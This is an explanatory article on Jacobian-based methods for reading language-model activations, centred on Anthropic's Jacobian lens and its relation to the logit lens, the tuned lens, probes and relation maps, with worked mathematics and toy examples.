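# Jacobian-based methods for reading the internal representations of language models

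## Activations, decoding into words, and the Jacobian

Jacobian-based methods read the internal state of a language model. They take the numbers a model computes partway through its work, estimate how a small change in them would change the later output, and turn the estimate into a ranked list of words. These methods are part of interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. The best known is the Jacobian lens, which researchers at the AI company Anthropic published in July 2026.

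Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, the model first identifies the animal as a spider and then retrieves the number of legs a spider has. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so a method for reading internal representations has to look for it in the model's activations.

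The model might not represent "spider" at all. If it was trained on enough text where "legs", "webs" and "8" appear together, it could in principle go straight from the prompt to the number. Alternatively, some of the numbers in the middle of the computation might represent "spider", and later steps might depend on them. Both processes produce "8", so someone who sees only the text can't tell them apart. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the research paper behind Anthropic's summary, reports that "spider" appears when the Jacobian lens decodes the middle layers, and that replacing it with "ant" changes the answer to "6". To judge that claim, one needs to know what the middle layers contain.

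### The residual stream and the unembedding matrix

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, over 250,000 in BLOOM). Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

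The model runs through its layers in order, and each layer computes an update from the stream and adds it back in:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation, the value of the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and one token position, and $F_\ell$ is that layer's update. What a layer adds stays in the stream until another layer cancels it, so a late layer can use information from a much earlier one. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat the stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate and which does no processing itself.

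The update at one position can also depend on earlier positions, which the formula doesn't show. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. In the spider prompt, "legs" comes seven words before "is". The model predicts the next word from the vector at "is" alone, so attention must already have brought over whatever "legs" and "webs" contribute. If the model represents "spider", the representation could be in the vector at "webs", the vector at "is", or both.

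After the last layer, the model normalises (roughly, rescales) the final activation and multiplies it by a fixed matrix $W_U$, called the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. A token's score is the inner product of its row with the normalised activation. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and "8" gets the highest. The model itself converts a vector into words only at this point, so earlier activations have no built-in translation into words.

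### Directions, probes and features

Examining an activation entry by entry reveals little because the individual entries have no special standing. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions. They assume that a concept corresponds to a fixed vector $\phi$ and that the projection $\phi^\top h$ measures how much of the concept the activation $h$ contains. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear methods do find and steer many concepts, but researchers have also documented representations that no single direction captures.

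Directions for different concepts also overlap, because there are probably far more concepts than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the shortage of dimensions by counting neurons. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

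Overlap between concept directions produces false signals. If three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, an activation that contains one unit of the first concept has a projection of −0.5 on each of the other two, although neither concept is present. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, so the false signals become small, but they don't disappear. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions in this way is called superposition. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, because neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, which it predicts, can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each concept its own.

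Linear probes are the oldest common method for finding a direction. A researcher collects activations, labels each one for a property such as whether it came from Spanish text, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. The classifier's weights give the direction. High accuracy shows that a linear rule can extract the property from the activations. To check how much of the accuracy comes from the probe itself, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and comparing the scores.

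A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns, without labels, a large dictionary of directions such that each activation is approximately a sum of a few of them. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and somebody has to work out afterwards what it represents. Unlike a probe, an SAE can find concepts nobody thought to look for. However, it is much more demanding to train, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the resulting features may play no causal role in the model.

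That warning applies to probes just as much. If a researcher can decode "spider" from an activation, the information is there, but the model may still do nothing with it. It could be left over from earlier processing, or the probe could have latched onto something that merely tends to accompany spiders. To find out, one has to intervene. A simple intervention is to remove the activation's component along the probe direction $w$,

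$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

and let the model run on from there. If it now gets the leg count wrong, the direction probably mattered, unless the removal also damaged some other concept that overlaps with it. If the answer stays right, less follows than one might think, since the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

*Verbalizable Representations* describes a representation that the Jacobian lens can decode but that the model doesn't use for every task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads a passage in Spanish, "Spanish" appears in the lens whether the task is to name the language or to continue the text. If the researchers replace "Spanish" with "French" in the activations, the model names French as the language but still continues the passage in fluent Spanish. The model obviously uses the fact that the text is Spanish when it continues the passage, but it doesn't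 rely on the copy that the lens displays. A question about whether a model uses some information therefore has to specify the direction, the layers and the task.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Probes answer questions that a researcher thought of in advance. Nobody would train a spider probe without already suspecting a spider. A decoder that returns words from the model's whole vocabulary avoids this, and the cheapest one reuses the dictionary that the model already has at the end. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 as the logit lens (a logit is a token's score before softmax). It takes an activation from a middle layer and treats it as if it were the final one:

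$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain what the logit lens assumes in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final activation equals $h_\ell$ plus the sum of all later updates. The logit lens sets that sum to zero. For the resulting word list to be meaningful, the direction that produces "spider" at the end of the model must already represent "spider" in the middle. This is reasonable to hope for, because the stream passes through each layer unchanged except for what that layer adds. But the architecture doesn't guarantee it, since later layers could re-encode the same information along different directions and the model would work just as well.

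The assumption held up well on GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that the decoded distributions moved more or less steadily towards the model's final answer from layer to layer. The method extracted little from the GPT-Neo models, however, and on BLOOM and OPT 125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half the layers the top word was often the input token.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" measured the bias of the logit lens. Over a large body of text, an unbiased lens would give each token the same average probability as the model's own output does. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's averages differed from the output's by 4 to 5 bits, whereas the outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. A word may therefore rank high in the lens's word lists simply because the lens favours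 it everywhere.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies the logit lens to a variant of the spider prompt, "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", in Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. At the lower layers displayed, the lens gives possible next words such as "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, followed by "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21. The logit lens results could mean that the model identifies the animal very late, but it's equally possible that "spider" was there well before, in coordinates that the unembedding matrix doesn't fit.

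Belrose and colleagues dealt with the mismatch by training a correction for each layer, which they call the tuned lens:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ represents the average of the updates that the logit lens omits. The matrix $A_\ell$ converts the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer. Training adjusts both to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the decoded distribution and the model's final distribution. Because the target is the model's output rather than the actual next word in the text, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about language that the model hasn't learned.

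The tuned lens works by its own standard. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, it predicted text better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A correction trained for one layer also usually worked on nearby layers. In Pythia 12B, it worked less well the more the activation statistics differed between the two layers (a rank correlation of −0.78), which fits the idea that the coordinates drift from layer to layer.

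For the spider prompt, though, the standard is the wrong one. The model's final output at "is" is "8", so training rewards a lens for producing "8" from the activation. If activations that contain "spider" tend to come before outputs of "8", the best-scoring correction maps "spider" to "8", and "spider" drops out of the list. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the answer on prompts with an unspoken intermediate, which is a concept that the model needs to reach its answer but that is in neither the prompt nor the output.

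Barez and colleagues classify the tuned lens as a correlational method for a related reason, although Belrose and colleagues did run causal tests. They located the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens, removed them from the model's activations, and found that these directions tended to have an outsized influence on the model's output too. This is evidence that the lens and the model rely on similar features to predict the next token, but it doesn't establish whether the words the lens produces identify the model's intermediate steps.

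### The Jacobian

The logit lens pretends that the later layers do nothing, and the tuned lens learns to guess where they end up. A third option is to ask what the later layers do to a change in the activation, and the Jacobian is the standard tool for that. It is easiest to see in a function of two variables. Take $x$ and $y$ as inputs and compute two outputs:

$$u = xy, \qquad v = x + y^2$$

At $x = 2$, $y = 3$ this gives $u = 6$ and $v = 11$. The Jacobian collects the four rates of change, with one row per output and one column per input:

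$$J = \begin{pmatrix} y & x \\ 1 & 2y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 1 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left entry means that $u$ grows by about 3 units for each unit increase in $x$. Multiplying $J$ by the vector of changes gives the predicted effect of changing both inputs.

| Increase in both $x$ and $y$ | Predicted change in $u$ and $v$ | Actual change in $u$ and $v$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
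| 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.07 | 0.0501 and 0.0701 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.51 and 0.71 |
| 1 | 5 and 7 | 6 and 8 |

The prediction is "first-order", meaning it keeps the terms proportional to the changes and drops their squares and products. The dropped terms are negligible only for small steps. Here, making the step ten times bigger makes the error a hundred times bigger.

The Jacobian is also specific to the point where it is computed. At $x = 0$, $y = 0$, the whole column for $y$ is zero, but moving $y$ from 0 to 3 raises $v$ by 9. A zero in a Jacobian means that a tiny change at that point has no first-order effect, though a bigger change, or the same change at another point, can still have an effect.

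In a language model, the inputs are the entries of an activation at some layer and position, and the outputs are the entries of the final activation at the same position or a later one. If the activations have 4,000 dimensions, the Jacobian has 16 million entries, each interpreted in the same way as the four above. Multiplying the Jacobian by the unembedding matrix gives the approximate effect of a small change in the input activation on the score of every token in the vocabulary.

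The logit lens replaces the Jacobian with the identity matrix $I$, which leaves a vector unchanged. A single layer computes $h + F(h)$, so its Jacobian is $I + F'(h)$, where $F'$ is the Jacobian of the update $F$. The logit lens drops $F'$ from every layer, leaving only $I$. Between two different positions, the Jacobian has no $I$ term. Any effect that the activation at "webs" has on the final activation at "is" runs through attention, and the logit lens leaves it out.

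A first-order approximation leaves out important effects in a network this nonlinear. A neuron whose input is well below its threshold doesn't respond to a small change, though a large one would switch it on, and an activation's "spider" component may not be a small change.

In the product $u = xy$, the effect of $x$ depends on $y$, so it was 3 at the first point and 0 at the second. Something similar presumably happens with the spider prompt. Pushing an activation towards "spider" should raise the score of "8" when the text asks for a number of legs, but do little for it when the text asks which animal spins webs. A Jacobian from a single prompt therefore mixes a direction's general effect with its effect in that particular text. The Jacobian lens averages over many texts to try to separate the two.

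## How the Jacobian lens is computed and what it measures

Suppose someone nudges the activation $h_{\ell,t}$, at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ of a text, by a tiny amount. The nudge changes the final activation at position $t$, and attention can carry it on to any later position $t'$. Earlier positions stay as they were. For each pair of positions with $t' \ge t$, the Jacobian

$$\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

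gives the first-order effect. A text of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, by averaging these matrices over all the pairs in a text and then over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, sampled from something like the data used for pretraining:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

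This gives one matrix per layer, and researchers use the same matrix for every text they want to read. They multiply an activation by it and then treat the result as the model treats its own final activation:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Sorting the tokens by score gives the readout, a ranked list of words.

The normalisation matters less than it might seem to. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), which takes the lens as its starting point, writes it out for models that use root-mean-square normalisation as $\Gamma z / r(z)$. Here $r(z)$ is the overall size of the vector $z$, and $\Gamma$ is a diagonal matrix of learned gains, one for each dimension. Dividing by $r(z)$ shrinks or stretches every token's score by the same factor, so it can't change the order of the list. The gains can, because they stretch some dimensions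 more than others. The order therefore depends only on an inner product:

$$\text{score}(w) \propto \langle d_\ell(w), h_\ell\rangle, \qquad d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\,\Gamma^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $w$. The direction $d_\ell(w)$ is the J-lens vector for $w$. The Anthropic paper defines these vectors as the rows of $W_U J_\ell$, which comes to the same thing if one folds the gains into $W_U$. Someone who cares only about spiders can skip the rest of the vocabulary and compute a single inner product, which works like a linear probe that needed no labelled examples.

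Since averaging and matrix multiplication are both linear, $J_\ell h$ is the average of the vectors obtained by multiplying $h$ by each individual Jacobian. The readout therefore describes how the final activations would change, on average over many texts, if a tiny multiple of $h$ were added to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ at a random position. The change is measured at that position and later ones, and the words at the top of the list are those it favours most on average. The text that $h$ came from affects the readout only through $h$, so the readout isn't a forecast of how that text will continue.

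### The algorithm and its cost

Computing 8,256 Jacobians for each text, each with perhaps 16 million entries, would be impractical. The algorithm finds their sum without computing each one, using backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks. In a single backward pass through the model, backpropagation finds the derivative of one number with respect to everything that number depends on.

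1. Run a text through the model and store the activations.
2. Pick one dimension $i$ of the final activation and add up its values at all positions in the text.
3. Run one backward pass from that sum. For every layer and every position $t$, this yields row $i$ of the Jacobians from $t$ to all later positions, already added together. Pairs with $t' < t$ contribute zero.
4. Average over the positions $t$. Row $i$ is now finished for every layer.
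5. Repeat for each remaining dimension, then average the matrices over all the texts.

Step 3 adds up the effects on later positions, whereas the formula averages them. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, likewise describes Anthropic's published code as summing over later positions and averaging over source positions and texts. For texts of equal length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalisation removes.

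*JLence*, an independent reimplementation, averages over pairs and uses the resulting factor to test its code. At the last layer, an activation affects only itself, so for a text of $S$ tokens the averaged matrix should have $2/(S+1)$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and it does. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix should also reproduce the logit lens, and the two outputs match exactly. The last check is to change an activation slightly, run the model, and compare the effect with the one the Jacobian predicts. The errors were between 0.5% and 2.1%. *J-Lens*, a post on applying the method to GPT-2, describes the same kind of check at higher numerical precision, with a maximum error below one part in a million. These tests show that the code computes the right derivatives, but not that the derivatives reveal anything interesting.

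Fitting a lens is slow but not prohibitively so, because each text requires computing one row of the Jacobian for each dimension of the residual stream. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis, reports that fitting a lens for GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters, 1,024 dimensions) took 22.4 seconds per text on one L4 graphics processor, and estimates about 6.7 hours for the full recipe of 1,000 texts. The earliest layer determines the fitting time, because a backward pass that reaches it has already gone through all the later ones.

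A lens only has to be computed once for each model. The *Jacobian Lens* folder on Hugging Face contains fitted lenses for several open models. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) uses precomputed Jacobians to measure a model's uncertainty and, where none exist, estimates them from generic, unlabelled prompts. Unlike the tuned lens, the J-lens has no training objective that could reward it for producing the model's eventual answer.

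Reading a layer with the lens takes more computation than one might expect, mainly because of the vocabulary. *Anthropic's J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2 medium, scoring every token at a single layer adds about 17% to the computation for each generated token, while scoring 1,000 chosen words at five layers adds less than 2%. A monitor that scores only a watchlist should use the raw scores, because softmax over the list always produces probabilities that sum to one. With a list of violent words, even a question about the weather in London would seem to contain violence.

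### A toy model with two words

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two words. The unembedding row for "spider" is $(1,0)$, the row for "eight" is $(0,1)$, and a middle-layer activation is $h = (0.2, 1)$. Normalisation with equal gains doesn't change how the two words rank, so this example omits it.

The logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0.2 and "eight" a score of 1, so "eight" comes first. Now suppose that the later layers exchange the two coordinates:

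$$J_A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_A h = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The J-lens ranks "spider" first. At this layer, the second coordinate promotes "spider", and the logit lens ranked the wrong word first because it used the last layer's coordinates. The unembedding matrix here is the identity, so the J-lens vectors are the rows of $J_A$, which are $(0,1)$ for "spider" and $(1,0)$ for "eight".

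In another text the later layers might behave differently. Let the second coordinate still promote "spider", but let the first one now suppress "eight":

$$J_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(J_A + J_B) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging leaves the vector for "spider" unchanged, but the vector for "eight" becomes $(0,0)$, so no activation can move "eight" up or down the list. In each text, a unit change in the first coordinate still changes the score of "eight" by one unit, but the two effects have opposite signs and cancel in the average.

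Such reversals are easy to imagine in real text. For example, a representation of a spider might make the word "spider" more likely when the text is about to name the animal, but less likely when the text has just named it and the pronoun "it" would be more natural.

### What averaging keeps

Averaging is central to the method. The Anthropic researchers use it to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from its use of the concept in one prompt. Very few texts mention how many legs a spider has, so the effect of the spider direction on "8" should almost vanish in the average. The tendency to say "spider" sooner or later should be present in many texts, so it should remain.

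In a hypothetical example, the spider direction raises "8" by 1 in one text out of 1,000 and has no effect on it in the others, so its average effect on "8" is 0.001. If the same direction raises "spider" by 0.05 in every text, the average is 0.05, and "spider" ranks far above "8". Averaging dilutes the effect on "8" even though no opposing effects cancel it. This is presumably why the J-lens is less prone than the tuned lens to skip ahead to the answer.

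An average effect isn't necessarily a general one. A direction that raises "spider" by 50 in one text and does nothing in the other 999 averages 0.05, the same as a direction that raises it by 0.05 in every text. This is a concern because the Anthropic researchers found that the Jacobians of individual samples are sometimes so heavy-tailed that the choice of estimator matters. The median across texts would distinguish the two cases, since it is 0 in the first and 0.05 in the second. The researchers tried the median and got broadly similar results, which is some evidence that a few unusual texts don't produce the readouts. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they took the median separately for each entry of the matrix, so the result, unlike the mean, depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

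Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. They measured the squared size of each pair's Jacobian in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. They found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total, and that this concentration increases in later layers. Many of the strong pairs link a position to itself or to a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or are influenced by many earlier positions.

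They then rebuilt the lens from only the strongest pairs, using 200 texts. They scored it by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words.

| Pairs of positions kept | Average count, six tasks | Count on multi-hop prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 18.71 | 16.58 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.60 | 15.58 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.14 | 16.35 |
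| Strongest 10% | 22.00 | 15.78 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.45 | 13.26 |

Discarding 80% of the pairs can therefore produce a lens that finds intermediates more often on average. If every pair carried a bit of the same general disposition, discarding most of them shouldn't help. Keeping only 1% makes the lens worse, so some breadth is useful. None of these filters beats the plain average on multi-hop prompts, where the model must work out one fact to reach another, as in the spider example.

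This experiment can't detect cancellation, because squared sizes are never negative. In the toy model, $J_A$ and $J_B$ each have a squared size (the sum of the squared entries) of 2, but their average has a squared size of 1. Averaging has removed half of what the later layers do, and this can't be seen from the sizes of the individual matrices. Comparing the squared size of the average Jacobian with the average squared size of the individual Jacobians at each layer would directly test how much the lens discards.

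A word that ranks high in the lens's word list has a J-lens vector that fits the activation well. A word missing from the list may also be missing from the activation, or its effects may depend so much on context that the average contains no usable direction for it. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, calls averaging over pretraining data a crude approach and predicts noisy directions, missed concepts and false positives.

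### From small changes to whole activations

A Jacobian describes small changes, but the lens multiplies it by an entire activation. Near a reference point $h_0$, the first-order approximation of a function $f$ is

$$f(h) \approx f(h_0) + J(h - h_0) = Jh + \big(f(h_0) - Jh_0\big)$$

The lens keeps $Jh$ and drops the constant in brackets. In the earlier example with $u = xy$ and $v = x + y^2$, the Jacobian at $x = 2$, $y = 3$ predicted small changes well. But multiplying it by the whole input $(2,3)$ gives $(12, 20)$, whereas the true outputs are $(6, 11)$. The difference, $(-6, -9)$, is the missing constant.

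If the aim were to predict the final activation, this would be a plain mistake. Yan and colleagues set out what the best prediction of the form $Wh + b$ looks like. Let $\mu$ be the average activation at the layer and $\bar y$ the average of the final activations that the lens targets. Then the best fit is

$$\bar y + W(h - \mu)$$

The best fit starts from the average outcome $\bar y$ and adjusts for how the activation $h$ differs from the average activation $\mu$. The J-lens can be split up in the same way, as $J\mu + J(h-\mu)$, but it starts from $J\mu$ instead of $\bar y$.

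Losing $\bar y$ may well be an advantage, because this term is the same for every activation and so can't show what a particular activation contains. It adds the same favoured words to every readout. When the Anthropic researchers compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicts better than the logit lens almost entirely because of its constant term. At those depths, the tuned lens hardly responds to the activation it is supposed to decode.

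Keeping $J\mu$ is harder to defend, as the toy model illustrates. Suppose the average activation at that layer is $\mu = (0, 1)$, so the activation $h = (0.2, 1)$ is close to average. Under $J_A$, the average activation alone contributes $(1, 0)$, which accounts for the whole score of "spider". $J_A$ maps the part that distinguishes $h$ from other activations, $(0.2, 0)$, to $(0, 0.2)$, which means "eight". The lens would therefore put "spider" first for nearly every text the model reads. How serious this is in a real model depends on how much of $J\mu$ points towards actual words. Subtracting $\mu$ before decoding would remove the contribution of $J\mu$, and comparing a readout with readouts from unrelated texts is a simple way to detect it.

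The missing constant doesn't affect the thought experiment of adding a tiny multiple of $h$ to random texts, which involves only a small change. The result is less accurate as a description of what the full-sized activation does in its own text, because the Jacobian leaves out neurons that respond only to large changes.

Yan and colleagues offer a partial justification for going from small changes to large ones. It rests on Stein's lemma, a result from statistics. If the activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average of the local slopes equals the slope of the best straight-line fit over the entire distribution:

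$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

So an average of purely local measurements would also be the best linear summary of large changes.

The lemma depends on the Gaussian assumption. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ in one dimension and $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the best-fit slope are both 3. If $h$ is instead always very close to either $-1$ or $1$, the average slope is still about 3, but the best-fit slope is about 1. Language model activations aren't exactly Gaussian. Yan and colleagues estimated that on Qwen3-8B, the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from curvature both shrink as the chosen layer gets closer to the end of the model. This is consistent with the observation that J-lens readouts are mostly noise in early layers. Their combined error is difficult to interpret because it adds two quantities with different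 units, a squared prediction error and a squared difference between matrices.

Another problem with the lemma is that it treats the final activation as a function of $h$ alone, when it also depends on the activations at other positions. Suppose texts with "spider" in the activation at "is" also tend to have "legs" somewhere earlier, and attention uses "legs" to promote "eight". A regression would wrongly attribute this effect to the spider direction. The Jacobian avoids this error because it measures the effect of changing the activation at one position while holding the others at that layer fixed.

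*Verbalizable Representations* describes a decoder called the template lens, built from the regression side of the lemma. For each of about 12,700 common words, the researchers averaged the activations at the end of passages that lead up to the word, subtracted the overall mean, and corrected for the covariance of the activations. If the lemma held exactly, the template lens should closely approximate the J-lens. In practice, it sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. The averaged derivative and the regression evidently differ, and the derivative keeps more of the intermediate steps.

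The review commissioned by Anthropic attributes the difference between regression and the Jacobian to the size of the push. A regression captures whatever tends to follow when basketball is represented in the model, including inferences computed from it in later layers. A tiny push towards basketball is too small to activate the neurons that compute those inferences, so the Jacobian mostly reflects what is already represented. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The push still passes through every neuron already active on the text, so each Jacobian includes some later processing, which averaging has to dilute.

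### Variations on the recipe

The definition leaves several choices open, and the Anthropic researchers tried alternatives for most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Choice | Default | Alternatives tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target layer | Second-to-last | Last |
| Attention patterns | Free to change | Frozen |
| Positions affected | Present and future | Present only, future only |
| Combining samples | Mean | Median, leaving out outliers |
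| Corpus | 1,000 texts of 128 tokens | 1 to 1,000 texts, restricted kinds of text, some positions left out |

The formula uses the final activation, but the default target is the second-to-last layer. The researchers found that including the last layer sometimes adds noise to the word lists, and they suspect that this layer mostly fine-tunes the next-token prediction. Stopping one layer early means applying the unembedding matrix to a vector that isn't quite in the matrix's coordinates. In effect, the method uses a Jacobian up to the second-to-last layer and a logit lens for the final step.

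An attention head multiplies information from other positions by weights that set how much each position counts. A small change in an activation can alter the information or the weights. Freezing the attention patterns holds the weights fixed, so only the change in the information remains.

The researchers scored each recipe by how high a known intermediate concept ranked in the readout, and by how much the model's output changed when they removed the corresponding direction from the activations. Most recipes did about equally well. The mean with the second-to-last layer as target was slightly better at finding intermediate concepts, and freezing attention could increase the effect on the output. The attention result suggests that the recipe with the best word lists may not give the best directions for interventions.

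Whether future positions matter is less settled than the paper's overall finding of robustness suggests. The review concludes from the same results that versions restricted to the present position only mildly beat the logit lens, and that future positions therefore explain most of the J-lens's advantage. In its example, "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", before the sentence mentions a sport. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word at that point but a plausible later one, so a lens that includes later positions is more likely to detect it. The review also reports that the researchers themselves consider the present-only version clearly better than the logit lens in earlier layers, where the tests may not detect the difference.

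Yan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B, with mixed results. Keeping only the same-position Jacobians lowered the average count of recovered intermediates from 18.71 to 17.07, while leaving them out lowered it further, to 15.02. This suggests that the same position contributes more on this model than the review's account implies. On the multi-hop prompts, however, the count was lower with only the same-position Jacobians (13.28) than without them (16.75), which would be expected if the model uses intermediate facts mainly at later positions.

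*Anthropic's J-Lens* tests a different modification on GPT-2 medium, where the plain J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the model's next token. A few directions in the Jacobian were about ten times as strong as the direct path through the residual stream, and they favoured grammar and punctuation over content. Replacing $J$ with $J + \lambda I$ improved its predictions at every layer. Since $(J + \lambda I)h = Jh + \lambda h$, this blends the J-lens with the logit lens. At layer 12 the blend scored 0.294, against 0.275 for the logit lens. These figures come from one small model, and they measure next-token prediction, which the J-lens isn't designed for. On Sonnet 4.5, the plain J-lens also predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, though it is better at finding intermediates.

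The corpus made little difference to the quality of the J-lens. The Anthropic researchers found no meaningful improvement when they left out the first few tokens of each text and positions followed by punctuation. The J-lens outperformed both the logit lens and the tuned lens with as few as 10 texts, and more texts improved it only modestly. Even 10 texts contain 82,560 pairs of positions, and most of the averaging takes place within texts.

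More data makes the matrix itself more precise. On GPT-2 medium, the sampling error fell with the square root of the number of texts, and layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20. At that rate, layer 4 would need 16 times as many texts to match layer 20's precision, and going from 10 texts to 1,000 should cut the sampling error by a factor of ten. If the readouts barely improve after that, their remaining errors must come mostly from the linear approximation, from effects that cancel or dilute in the average, or from the restriction to concepts with single-token names, rather than from noise in the choice of texts.

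## Other uses of the Jacobian, from single prompts to single relations

The Jacobian lens averages its derivatives over a thousand unrelated texts. Earlier researchers who used Jacobians on language models averaged them over a narrower range of texts or didn't average them.

| Method | Derivative of | With respect to | Averaged over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacobian lens | Final activations at the same and later positions | One middle-layer activation | General text |
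| Relation map | Final activation where the model gives its answer | Activation at the subject's last token | A few examples of one relation |
| Detached Jacobian | Final activation at the end of a prompt | The vectors that enter the first layer | Nothing |
| Attribution patching | One number, such as a token's score | Any internal activation | Nothing |

### Maps for a single relation

In the sentence "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", a relation (playing an instrument) links a subject to an object. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one linear map could take a model from subject to object for every subject of a relation. Let $s$ be the activation at the subject's last token in a middle layer, and let $f(s)$ be the final activation from which the model predicts the object. The map is

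$$f(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \mathrm{mean}_i\, J_i, \qquad b = \mathrm{mean}_i\,[f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i]$$

where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $f$ at example subject $s_i$, and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. A map built from other musicians should take the activation for "Miles Davis" to a vector that decodes to "trumpet".

Unlike the J-lens, this map keeps the constant term. Substituting $b$ into the formula gives $\mathrm{mean}_i\,[f(s_i) + \beta J_i(s - s_i)]$, where only the second part depends on the subject $s$. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) explains that without scaling, the first part dominates and the map returns much the same object for every subject. A $\beta$ above 1 amplifies the difference between the subject and the examples.

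A map counts as faithful when its top word matches the model's own top word, whether or not that word is correct. When Rohweder and colleagues repeated the procedure on the open model OLMo-3-7B, the map for a country's capital was faithful 87.5% of the time and the map for a person's father only 7.5%. Both figures are somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues chose the layer and $\beta$ on the same subjects they scored. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that most of the relations whose maps failed had names of people or companies as answers, and suspected that there are too many such names for a single activation to encode.

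Later studies cast doubt on whether each map captures a distinct relation. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applies each map to the subjects of every other relation and concludes that the maps extract coarse-grained content shared across relations. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, call the Jacobian approximation crude and test linearity with a trained probe instead. They find that linearity varies with the model and the phrasing of the question.

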